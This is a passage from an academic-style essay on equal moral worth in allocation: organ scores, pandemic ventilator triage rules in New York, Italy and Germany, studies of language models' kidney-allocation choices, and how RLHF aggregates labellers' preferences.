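The weights also mean little until we know what 0 and 1 stand for. If we redrew the survival scale so that Ruth's 0.3 became 0 and Omar's 0.8 became 1, Omar would win under both sets of weights, by 35 to 20 and by 32 to 24. The opposite happens with the UK liver score, which gives a day of survival after a transplant the same weight as a day of survival without one. Predicted survival after a transplant varies so little between patients that it hardly affects the ranking. People who take part in an exercise like the American one therefore need to know how much patients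 differ on each goal, as well as judge how important it is.

Some parts of the lung score have little to do with how much a patient would benefit. Living donors receive points in return for having given an organ to someone else. A past donation, like a doctor's promise to a patient, is a legitimate reason to give someone priority, but anonymity leaves it out. Children receive 20 points, far more than the gap between Ruth and Omar, so either of them would easily outrank the other if they were 17. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children in the UK had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. In December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children much higher priority.

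The points for blood type are meant to even out patients' chances of finding a match. Type O patients can receive lungs only from type O donors, but those lungs can also go to patients with other blood types. After the new score began, type O patients received fewer transplants than the network had intended, so in September 2023 it gave them more points. The goal stayed the same, but the network could not tell how many points were needed to meet it until patients had started to lose out.

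## Triage when not everyone can be treated

Triage means deciding which patients get treatment first, or at all, when there is not enough for everyone. Donor organs are always scarce, so transplant services can revise the scores they use to rank patients as results come in. Ventilators and intensive-care beds usually run short only in an emergency, and officials try to write the rules for sharing them beforehand. New York, Italy and Germany have all had triage rules that someone could defend as treating patients as equals, yet the same ventilator could go to a different patient depending on which rules were used.

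In 2009 the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel sorted the principles behind such rules into four groups, which Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, summarise as follows:

- favouring the worst-off patients
- treating patients equally
- maximising total benefits
- promoting or rewarding social usefulness

"Treating patients equally" is a narrower idea than equal worth. It covers methods such as lotteries, which give everyone the same chance. Social usefulness can be a reason to favor a patient in two ways. Giving a ventilator to a nurse because she will recover and treat other patients is a way of saving more lives. Giving it to her as a reward resembles the points that past donors receive in the US lung score. Persad and his co-authors thought that the weight of each principle depends on the circumstances.

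### New York's and Italy's guidance

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) are voluntary rules for an influenza pandemic, and their main goal is to save the most lives. The Task Force counts a life as saved if the patient survives the acute illness, however long she lives afterwards. The protocol has three steps:

1. Doctors exclude patients who would die immediately or almost immediately even with aggressive treatment.
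2. A triage officer or committee, who has no contact with the patients, gives each one a colour. Red patients come first, because they will probably recover with a ventilator and probably die without one. Yellow patients, whose chances are uncertain, come next. Blue patients will probably die even with a ventilator, and green patients don't need one.
3. Doctors reassess everyone on a ventilator after 48 hours, after 120 hours and every 48 hours from then on. A blue or yellow patient who is not improving can lose the ventilator to a red patient who is waiting.

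If several red patients have nearly equal chances, the hospital holds a lottery. But if the group includes both adults and children, a child may get the ventilator, because the Task Force found a strong public preference for saving children. It refused to count old age against anyone because it considered that discriminatory. It also rejected order of arrival, a lottery and priority for health workers as the main method.

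New York puts total benefits first and uses equal chances to break ties. This is close to utilitarianism with an unusual measure of benefit, since each survivor counts as one whether she will live for one more year or fifty. The UK liver score stopped counting years of survival after five, and New York stops even sooner. Its treatment of age is harder to explain, because a 17-year-old can get priority over an 18-year-old in a tie, while a 20-year-old and a 90-year-old draw lots. Priority for those who have lived the fewest years would favour the younger patient in both cases.

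Italy's 2020 guidance on intensive care, by Vergano and colleagues, also aimed to maximise benefits. Echenique and colleagues quote its underlying principle of saving scarce resources for patients with a "much greater probability of survival and life expectancy". Under this principle, hospitals should not admit people simply in order of arrival when a later patient has much better prospects. Because the principle includes life expectancy, it also counts future years of life, which New York's guidance does not.

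Suppose a woman of 35 and a man of 70 need the last ventilator, and both will die without it. With it, she would have a 60% chance of surviving and living another 40 years, and he would have a 65% chance of surviving and living another 10. Her expected gain is 24 years and his is 6.5, so the Italian principle favours her. In New York both would probably be classed as red, and if their chances count as nearly equal, they would draw lots. Both answers are consistent with equal worth, since neither depends on who the patients are.

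New York's rules also apply to people who permanently depend on a ventilator, but only if they go to an acute-care hospital, where they would have to compete with everyone else. The Task Force rejected including all long-term users because removing their ventilators would probably kill them. In April 2020 the advocacy group Disability Rights New York filed a federal complaint about the guidelines, and the New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) addressed the issue in a letter nine days later.

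### What German law forbids

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had considered how to weigh lives long before the pandemic. Its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* concerned a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if this was the only way to stop the hijackers from using it to kill people. The Court affirmed that "Each human life is equally valuable" and struck the law down.

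A utilitarian could start from the same sentence and reach the opposite conclusion. If the plane carries 100 people and would kill 1,000 on the ground, she would shoot it down because each life has equal value. The Court instead held that the state must respect the dignity of each innocent person on board and may not treat anyone as a mere object. On this view, a person's dignity does not depend on how long they will live, so it is the same for passengers who may have only minutes left. The Court had no such objection to shooting down a plane with only the hijackers on board.

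The judgment resembles the view of rights Nagel described, in which each person can veto certain things that others might do to her. Lepsius reads it as a clear ban on the state weighing the lives in the plane against those on the ground. But the judgment concerned killing people, and a doctor who gives the only ventilator to one patient does not kill the other. Accepting the judgment therefore leaves open whether to save the larger number, which Parfit and Taurek disagreed about.

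A second case did concern triage. During the Covid-19 pandemic, German doctors relied on recommendations from professional associations because no law covered what to do if intensive care ran short. Nine people complained that parliament had left them unprotected. They feared that doctors would treat their disabilities as additional illnesses or signs of frailty and therefore underrate their chances. Eight of them won. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* held that the legislature had to protect disabled people from disadvantage in triage, but gave lawmakers wide leeway over how.

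The 2021 ruling therefore excluded one kind of discrimination but did not choose a principle for ranking patients. It also showed a limit of the anonymity test. A rule that ranks people by their chance of survival can pass that test as written and still wrong a disabled patient if the doctor underestimates her chance.

Parliament responded in December 2022 with a statute, which the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) describes. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and could not count disability, age or frailty against anyone. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The statute also forbade doctors to take treatment from one patient to give it to another.

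The statute's rule for choosing between new patients served the aim of saving the most lives, as New York's guidelines do, but the ban on moving treatment from one patient to another could reduce the number saved. Suppose a patient on a ventilator has a 10% chance of survival, while a new arrival has a 70% chance with the ventilator and none without it. In 100 such cases, leaving the ventilators in place would save about 10 people, and moving them would save about 70 if the first patients then died. A defender of the ban could reply that taking away a machine that keeps someone alive is closer to killing her than never connecting it. The ban is consistent with equal worth because it protects whoever is already on a ventilator, but it gives an advantage to people who fall ill early.

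| Rule | What decides between new patients | The woman of 35 or the man of 70 | Moving a ventilator already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2015 | Chance of surviving the acute illness, grouped by colour | A lottery, if their chances count as nearly equal | Allowed after an official assessment |
| Italy, 2020 | Chance of survival and life expectancy | The woman | Fits the principle if the new patient's prospects are much better |
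| Germany, 2022 (now void) | Short-term chance of survival | The man | Forbidden |

Doctors challenged the German statute, and the Constitutional Court declared it void in an order published in November 2025. The Court found that the statute interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to make such a rule. It did not decide whether the content of the rule was acceptable. According to the Library of Congress, two of the eight judges dissented.

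The duty to protect disabled people remained, and the states could now pass their own laws. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the disability commissioners of the federal government and the states urged the states to agree on uniform protection. A commentator on Verfassungsblog (2025) complained that the Court had blamed the legislature for failing to act and then, four years later, told it that it had no power to act. In Kirby's terms, the Court struck down the statute on a question of authority, without deciding how to weigh patients' interests.

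### A formula that changes with the circumstances

Doctors often treat the sickest patients first, but in a disaster they may prioritize those most likely to survive. Echenique and colleagues describe how, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, staff at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans were surrounded by floodwater and without power. The staff first evacuated patients who could walk and left the critically ill until last. Echenique and colleagues looked for a single social welfare function that would fit both practices. It would become more utilitarian as a society's overall welfare fell, and closer to maximin, which gives priority to the worst off, as welfare rose.

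Deciding which of two patients should get the only ventilator is difficult. For example, the weaker patient might have a 10% chance of survival without it, and the stronger one a 50% chance. The ventilator would double either patient's chance, to 20% for the weaker or 100% for the stronger.

| Who gets the ventilator | Weaker patient's chance | Stronger patient's chance | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
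| The weaker patient | 20% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| The stronger patient | 10% | 100% | 55% | 10% |

The utilitarian average favours the stronger patient, and maximin favours the weaker one. Suppose a planner decides to use the average in a crisis, defined as welfare below 40%, and maximin otherwise. If she uses the average, she helps the stronger patient and welfare is 55%, so she should have used maximin. If she uses maximin, she helps the weaker patient and welfare is 20%, so she should have used the average. She faces the same problem with any cutoff between 20% and 55%.

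Echenique and colleagues solve this by requiring consistency. The level of welfare that determines the rule must be the same as the level that the rule produces. In the simplest version of their formula, welfare v appears on both sides:

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest

The higher welfare is, the more weight the lowest chance gets. Solving for v gives

v = average / (1 + average − lowest)

Helping the stronger patient scores 0.55/1.45, or about 0.38, and helping the weaker one scores 0.35/1.15, or about 0.30, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator. We can check the first score by putting 62% of the weight on 0.55 and 38% on 0.1, which also gives about 0.38.

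The verdict changes if both patients have good prospects. Suppose their chances without the ventilator are 40% and 50%. Helping the weaker patient then scores 0.57 and helping the stronger one scores 0.54, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator. If we halve every chance, helping the stronger patient scores higher, by 0.304 to 0.302. Under the Atkinson formula, halving every chance would not change the ranking, because multiplying everyone's level by the same number never does.

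In a larger population, the supply of ventilators matters too. Suppose again that weaker patients have a 10% chance of surviving, stronger ones have a 50% chance, and a ventilator doubles a patient's chance. With enough ventilators for half the patients, the formula puts the weaker ones first if they make up less than about 19% of the total. With enough for only a fifth, that threshold falls to 15%. If 17% of a hospital's patients were weaker, this drop in supply would therefore shift priority from them to the stronger patients.

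If there are too few ventilators for all the weaker patients, the formula always puts the stronger ones first, because it gives extra weight only to the lowest chance, which stays at 10% if even a small fraction of the weaker group goes without one. A prioritarian would object that every weaker patient who gets a ventilator is a badly off person who benefits, whether or not someone else remains at 10%.

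The main premise behind the formula is an axiom called increasing inequality aversion. If an unequal outcome is better than one where everyone has the same level, it must remain better when we shrink all the levels in the same proportion. Echenique and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies this axiom and four others, including a weak Pareto principle, exactly when a formula of this general kind represents it. The axioms don't include anonymity, so the general formula could always favour one named person. As with Harsanyi's theorem, we have to add equal worth as a separate assumption.

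They also study the opposite axiom, decreasing inequality aversion, which makes priority for the worst off stronger as welfare falls. In their example, we might prefer two people earning $50,000 each to one earning $95,000 and the other $25,000, since the equal outcome keeps both further from poverty. If we double all the incomes, we might prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each. During the Asian financial crisis that began in 1997, Indonesia's government similarly directed scholarships to the poorest students. Even within one pandemic, officials might use ventilators to save the most lives while giving the first vaccines to the most vulnerable. Someone who accepts equal worth can adopt either axiom or neither.

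Triage may not require a self-referring formula. A hospital could instead define a crisis by the number of patients per ventilator, which does not depend on who gets the ventilators. Echenique and colleagues reply that the planner would then have to justify both her definition of a crisis and the rule she would apply in one. They are right, but anyone who uses their formula also has to justify how quickly the weight on the worst off rises.

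The other doubt is whether doctors' values change in a crisis at all. If one patient will die within the hour and another can wait until tomorrow, treating the sicker one first saves both. If there will only be enough treatment for one, a doctor trying to save the most lives would choose the patient with the better chance of surviving with treatment. A utilitarian could therefore switch from the first practice to the second in a crisis without becoming more or less averse to inequality.

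### What language models choose

People can ask a language model who should get a kidney without first writing a triage rule, and researchers have begun to study the answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. Each model was given the same 14 choices 60 times, between pairs of patients described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People who had faced these choices went against the majority 17.31% of the time, while the rates reported for individual models ranged from 0.24% to 6.19%.

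A hospital might welcome such consistency, since it would not want two identical patients to get different answers. But a clinician who sees one firm answer may not realise how many people would have chosen differently. The models also rarely tossed a coin when Dickerson and colleagues gave them that option.

In another test, the patients differed in age, drinking and general health. Most of the 289 human participants gave age more weight than drinking, but they would sometimes choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever the other differences were. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. In effect, these models gave one attribute absolute priority, which goes much further than treating it as relevant.

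*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found almost the opposite of this decisiveness. It tested 12 newer and older models, seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The models could give the only kidney to patient A, give it to patient B or decide at random. Patient A had no history of harmful behaviour, while patient B had drunk heavily, used drugs or smoked, but had since stopped.

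| Who answered | Gave the kidney to patient A |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with reasoning | 9.4% |

In most of their remaining answers, the models chose to decide at random, though Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and GPT-5.4-mini chose B about a fifth of the time. The models held B about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But the models thought it more unfair to decide by that behaviour, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

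Changing the random option to "flip a coin" made little difference, so Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the patients. Here A and B were medically alike and differed only in a way that most of the models considered irrelevant. A lottery between them also doesn't reduce the number of lives saved, unlike one between patients with different prognoses.

Both answers are compatible with equal worth, because people who accept it can still disagree about whether B's responsibility weakens B's claim. The New York guidelines, which exclude social criteria and use lotteries between patients with equal chances, would have led to the same answer as the models gave. Most people in the one sample surveyed disagreed with that answer, but a survey cannot establish which answer was right.

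The third study, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), covered a wider range of decisions. It gave 11 models 208 cases about patients with rare diseases. In each case, a model had to choose between two defensible actions and answer with a single letter. The researchers had labelled each action with the value it promoted: the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, the patient's own choice or justice. When justice was one of the two values, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time. Within justice, they tended to favour what the researchers called equal distribution over need.

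Zhao and colleagues describe equality as a concern about whether very expensive therapies are justifiable when they take a disproportionate share of a limited budget. But a utilitarian could also refuse a $2 million treatment because the money would do more good elsewhere. A model that refuses the treatment has therefore not clearly preferred equality to the greatest total benefit.

The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the chosen value's association with the decision-maker was 0.50, compared with 0.07 for its association with the model. Among OpenAI's closed models, the odds of respecting the patient's own choice were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. But the researchers did not take one case and change only the decision-maker. Committees appeared mostly in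 cases about allocating resources, so some of the difference may come from the cases. GPT-4.1 also wrote the first drafts of all the cases, so they may reflect what that model tends to present as a dilemma.

A hospital can learn from such studies that a model leans a certain way in a certain kind of case, but not how the model would behave with real medical records or what reason there is for the rule it seems to follow. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Fair Like Us?* that when models judged how to divide goods, the standard of fairness they used depended mainly on how the question was asked. A designer who wants a particular triage rule would do better to state it and test whether the model follows it.

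Another option is to train a model to answer as people do. Dickerson and colleagues had 132 people each judge 40 pairs of patients, then trained four small models on each person's first 30 choices and tested them on the last 10. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree. When people could also choose to toss a coin, training raised its accuracy from 45% to 66%. The trained models learned to toss coins, but not when people would. More than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

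## Combining many people's preferences when training an AI model

A developer who wants a model to answer as people do has to decide how it should answer when people disagree. Most developers collect judgements from many people and train one model on all of them. Training this way always combines the judgements by some rule, even if no one chose that rule.

### Training from human feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, divide it into three steps:

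1. Developers train a general language model on good examples of a task, such as dialogue or summarising.
2. They show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. They then fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers, so that its scores predict people's choices as well as possible.
3. They train the language model to give answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they had after step 1.

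The fit in step 2 assumes that a single set of scores lies behind everyone's choices. If answers a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the predicted chance that a labeller prefers a is

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts an even split when two answers have equal rewards, and a 73% chance that the higher-reward answer is preferred when the rewards differ by 1. Two people who disagree have the same effect on the fit as one person who keeps changing her mind.

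Pooling gives every label equal weight, so someone who labels a thousand pairs has a hundred times the influence of someone who labels ten, and people who label nothing have no influence. Even if everyone labels the same number of pairs, a reward model fitted to the pooled labels follows one particular voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it ranks answers by their Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

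### Two groups and three answers

Suppose a model could answer a question with X, Y or Z. Group 1 makes up 55% of the population and values the answers at 1, 0.3 and 0. Group 2 makes up the other 45% and values them at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The Nash product in the table multiplies everyone's utilities together, which here means raising each group's utility to the power of its population share and multiplying the results. One very low utility pulls the product down, so the rule favours compromises, though less strictly than maximin does.

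| Rule | X | Y | Z | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, pair by pair | Beats Y and Z | Beats Z | Beats neither | X |
| Total utility, per person | 0.595 | 0.39 | 0.18 | X |
| Borda count | 55% | 72.5% | 22.5% | Y |
| Maximin | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | Y |
| Nash product | 0.355 | 0.378 | 0 | Y |

All five rules are anonymous, since their rankings would stay the same if a person from each group swapped utilities. They also all rank Y above Z, as everyone in the population does. Equal worth therefore gives no reason to prefer X to Y or Y to X.

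Suppose labellers always choose the answer they prefer and compare each pair equally often. The fitted rewards are then about 0.99 for X, 1.52 for Y and 0 for Z. The reward model predicts that 37% of people prefer X to Y, although 55% do. Y has the higher reward because it beats Z every time, while X beats Z only 55% of the time. X would have the higher reward if we removed Z, or if labellers compared X with Y more than four and a half times as often as each of the other pairs. A developer can therefore change the winner by deciding which answers to show people, without changing anyone's preferences.

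Labellers can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in group 1 claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average win rate would fall to 45% and X would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is well known for creating this kind of incentive.

### The missing common scale

Majority rule and the Borda count use only the order in which people rank the answers. Total utility, maximin and the Nash product need utilities that we can compare between groups. Group 1's utilities run from 0 to 1 and group 2's from 0.1 to 0.5. If we stretch group 2's scale to run from 0 to 1, its utilities become 0 for X, 1 for Y and 0.75 for Z, and Y overtakes X in total utility, by 0.615 to 0.55. If we instead add 0.3 to each of group 2's original utilities, X still has the highest total utility, but maximin and the Nash product switch from Y to X.

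Neither change alters which answer anyone prefers. Labellers who always chose the answer they preferred would give the same labels in all three versions, so nobody could tell from the labels which answer has the greatest total. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover how answers rank by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Stretching everyone's scale to the same range assumes that the gap between the best and worst answers matters as much to one group as to the other, even though it may look like equal treatment. If group 2 really cares less about this question, stretching its scale overstates how much it cares. People can agree that the two groups have equal moral worth without knowing whether their interests are equally strong.

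In practice, researchers often estimate how strongly people prefer one answer to another from how consistently they choose it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers an answer by 1 unit chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 3 units chooses it 95% of the time. If random errors are equally large for everyone, people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences. But a careful labeller with mild preferences may choose more consistently than a tired labeller with strong ones.

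How strongly people hold a preference can matter a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. If 80% of customers each gained 1 unit from this and 20% each lost 10, customers would lose 1.2 units on average. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

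### Maximin training

Chakraborty and colleagues object that a single reward model serves distinctive minorities badly. They prove a lower bound on how much worse a group does than it would with a model trained for it alone. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the labels falls. They tested this with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equally large, one reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the second group's, which is worse than guessing.

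Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, starts by sorting labellers into groups. It fits several reward models, assigns each labeller to the one that best predicts her choices, refits each model to its own labellers, and repeats until the groups stop changing. When training the language model, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

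In one test, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model. The model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. The model trained with ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one data won 55.1% and 45.1%. The majority lost nothing from maximin, so the test did not include the hard case in which helping the worst-off group makes everyone else much worse off.

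The method applies maximin to groups, so a dissatisfied person in a satisfied group gets no priority. It also needs reward levels that can be compared across groups, but preference comparisons determine only the differences between rewards within each group. Adding a constant to every reward in one group leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but it can change which group counts as worst off.

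Later work has mostly addressed other difficulties. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses the case where a minority group supplies too few labels to train a good reward model of its own, by letting the groups' models share what their preferences have in common. *MPO* (2025) offers an alternative to training several reward models and balancing them during reinforcement learning, which takes more compute and can be unstable.

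Training a model to maximize the lowest group's reward may not be the best way to help the worst-off group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared fixed rules, such as using the average or the minimum of the groups' rewards, with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly. The adaptive rule left the worst-served group better off than averaging did. In *APPA* (2026), another adaptive rule gave that group higher scores than training on the minimum did. Training on the minimum still did well on a fairness index, which is highest when all groups get the same reward. But a model can score well on such an index by serving every group equally badly, a problem Parfit called levelling down.

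Developers can apply a welfare standard even earlier, when deciding whose feedback to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) does this so that the quality of the data, as well as the training objective, reflects a view about whom to help.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues take average utility as their goal and show that the standard fit does not achieve this because it gives strong preferences too little weight. When the differences between compared answers are normally distributed, the fit in effect multiplies each person's utilities by the average variance of that person's choices before averaging across people. For a single pair, the variance is 0.25 for someone equally likely to choose either answer and about 0.01 for someone who chooses the same answer 99% of the time.

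In their simplest example, 70% of people prefer answer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer answer B by 10 units, so B is better on average by 2.3 units. But those who prefer A choose it 73% of the time, so A gets about 51% of all labels and the higher reward. This would still happen if the minority preferred B by a thousand units.

The standard fit adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the actual ones. The sign estimator instead adjusts them to get as few labels as possible the wrong way round, so it tends to score the majority's choice higher on each pair. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average. Roughly, this means that for everyone who values an answer 2 units above the average, someone else values it 2 units below.

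The method depends mainly on the symmetry assumption, which guarantees that the majority preference matches the average preference. The two do not match for A and B, where the sign estimator would choose A, just as the standard fit does. It would also choose X over Y whether or not we stretched group 2's scale. The method therefore reaches the utilitarian answer when disagreement is balanced, but it does not protect a small group with a great deal at stake.

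Aouad and colleagues did not assume symmetry in their experiments. They used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions, and had GPT-4o-mini estimate each one's preferences over 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. They represented the true average preference and each estimate of it as directions in a space of features. The standard fit was about 63 degrees from the true direction, and the sign estimator was 41 degrees from it. The standard fit disagreed with the true average on roughly 13% of pairs, and the sign estimator on less than 8%. The sign estimator also beat the method that Chakraborty and colleagues use to sort labellers into groups, which improved on the standard fit with two groups but got worse with three or five. These gains are substantial for anyone who accepts average utility as the target, but Aouad and colleagues assumed that target.

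### Pooled training as a random choice of labeller

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examine how a trained model affects each person's welfare. They assume that a person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as length or warmth. A model's impact is a list of how much more or less of each feature it delivers than a model that picks between two answers at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature.

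They prove that the impacts models can achieve, or come arbitrarily close to, form a convex set, so any mixture of two such impacts is also in the set. Maximising a weighted total of people's welfare then becomes a linear optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve.

They also prove that pooled RLHF gives each person the same expected welfare as the much simpler procedure of drawing a labeller at random for each question and doing what she would choose. This holds if the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. In the example of X, Y and Z, the fitted model picks X over Y 37% of the time and X over Z 73% of the time, whereas labellers would pick X 55% of the time in both comparisons. Overall, the model picks X exactly as often as randomly drawn labellers would.

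The random-labeller result is compatible with the Borda count because they describe different uses of the reward model. The first applies to a model that varies its answers in line with the fitted probabilities, while the second matters when a developer trains the model to give the highest-scoring answer every time. The difference also affects whether labellers have a reason to lie. If we follow a random labeller on each question, group 1 gains nothing by claiming to prefer Z to Y, since the lie only makes the model give Z more often when the alternative is Y.

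Following random labellers can have very bad results by utilitarian standards. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it may achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible total utility, for example when a few people have very strong preferences and nearly everyone else has weak preferences the other way. They did not find such extreme conflicts in their data on kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

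A designer who worries about harm to individuals can set a welfare floor for each person and maximise the total subject to those floors. In the running example, suppose the model can vary its answers and each group must get at least 0.3 on average. Giving X every time would leave group 2 at 0.1. The best permitted mixture gives X and Y equally often, which lowers average utility from 0.595 to about 0.49. The highest floor that both groups can reach is about 0.43, which requires giving X 18% of the time. Setting the floor that high is equivalent to applying maximin to each group's average utility.

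Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that floors work by adding weight to the people who would otherwise fall below them. In the example, group 1's weight stays at 0.55, and group 2's has to rise from 0.45 to about 0.96 before X and Y tie and the model can mix them. The rule is still anonymous, because group 1 would get the same protection if it were below the floor.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people in the chatbot data. The utilitarian optimum, pooled RLHF and the random choice of labeller each left some people worse off than a model that answered at random would. Setting a floor on each person's welfare removed the larger losses but lowered average welfare, mainly because of the few people whose floors were hardest to meet. The approach assumes a weighted utilitarian total, which they support with Harsanyi's theorem, and the designer chooses the floors. They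 say that who should make such choices is a question of governance, which they leave open.

### When everyone agrees and training does not

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher Borda count, because it beats every rival at least as often as the other does. But this guarantee depends on a reward model that can score each answer independently. Real reward models score answers by their features, so improving the score of one answer can worsen that of another. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies when this violates the Pareto principle.

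One of their examples needs only one labeller. Suppose answers have two features, and she gives them weights of 0.5 and 1. Answer P has features (1, 0), Q has (0, 0) and R has (−0.1, 0.1). She values the three at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she prefers R to Q. We fit a reward model to her comparisons and require the squares of its two weights to add up to 1. P differs greatly from the other two on the first feature, so the loss falls most if the scores separate P clearly from them. The best fit therefore has weights of about 1.00 and 0.06. R then scores about −0.09, below Q's score of 0, which reverses her preference between them.

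With several labellers, we don't need to impose such a limit, because their disagreements already penalise large weights. Making the reward model more flexible does not always avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations remain possible for polynomial reward models of any fixed degree, even with just three voters, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters have a suitable limit.

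Linear reward models do satisfy the Pareto principle, under some further assumptions, if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction of the feature space and always by the same distance. Real data will not look like this, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations by choosing which pairs to compare. Even under these ideal conditions, the reward model can rank answers differently from a consistent majority.

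The only requirement in this work is that the model respect unanimous preferences, which takes no common scale of utility and no view about how to divide benefits. Failing to meet it is therefore more troubling than a disagreement about how to divide benefits. A model fitted to everyone's pooled labels can ignore who gave each label, as anonymity requires, and still override a unanimous preference. This violates the Pareto principle, the other half of the test for equal worth.

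### Combining interests and combining opinions

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes two things a developer might combine. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on a decision, such as its effects on different people. Social aggregation combines different people's preferences or judgements about what to do.

Two ways of doing moral aggregation can give different results. For example, a content-moderation system might have to decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture shows a naked child, but it is also a historical document and in the public domain. A system that counts the considerations for and against removal would keep it, by two to one. If any serious objection were enough to rule out an option, neither removing nor keeping the picture would be acceptable. A company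 that finds it too hard to choose between these methods might ask thousands of users to vote instead.

Baum and Slavkovik argue that voting only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often out of sight. The company still has to decide who gets a vote, how to record people's views and which voting rule to use.

Counting people's opinions equally is closer to Kirby's Equal Authority than to equal worth. If most labellers think a hospital should treat citizens before foreigners, pooling their labels counts every labeller equally but produces a model that fails anonymity for the patients. The company in the Pell Grant example mixes the two kinds of aggregation in another way, by asking customers for their opinion of the content and then treating the answers as measures of how much each customer stood to gain or lose.

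Baum and Slavkovik are also cautious about requiring anonymity when combining people's preferences. They suggest that people's cultural background or experience may sometimes justify giving their views more weight, and that an assistant on someone's phone should follow that person's values rather than an average of everyone's. These seem like reasonable exceptions for opinions, but they don't show that anyone's wellbeing matters more than anyone else's.

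### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating people's combined preferences as the goal of training. Labellers usually answer a narrow question, such as which response is more helpful or less harmful. Their answers don't necessarily show what would be good for them, or what they would think best after considering everyone affected. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether it should write them. One could instead let copyright holders veto such use, on the ground that they could reasonably reject a principle permitting it. And if most labellers don't notice a kind of discrimination, a model that learns from the majority won't avoid it.

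Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences without further moral argument. They propose that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate standards for its particular role, an approach they call broadly contractualist.

People may not agree on what standards an AI should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers could use standards people would hypothetically agree to, and that groups can run separate systems when one group's system hardly affects the others. They think people are more likely to agree on a few norms than on a single scale for everyone's preferences. That is plausible for norms such as refusing to help someone commit violence, but less so when the system has to allocate something scarce, because any standard precise enough to decide who gets it will be worse for somebody.

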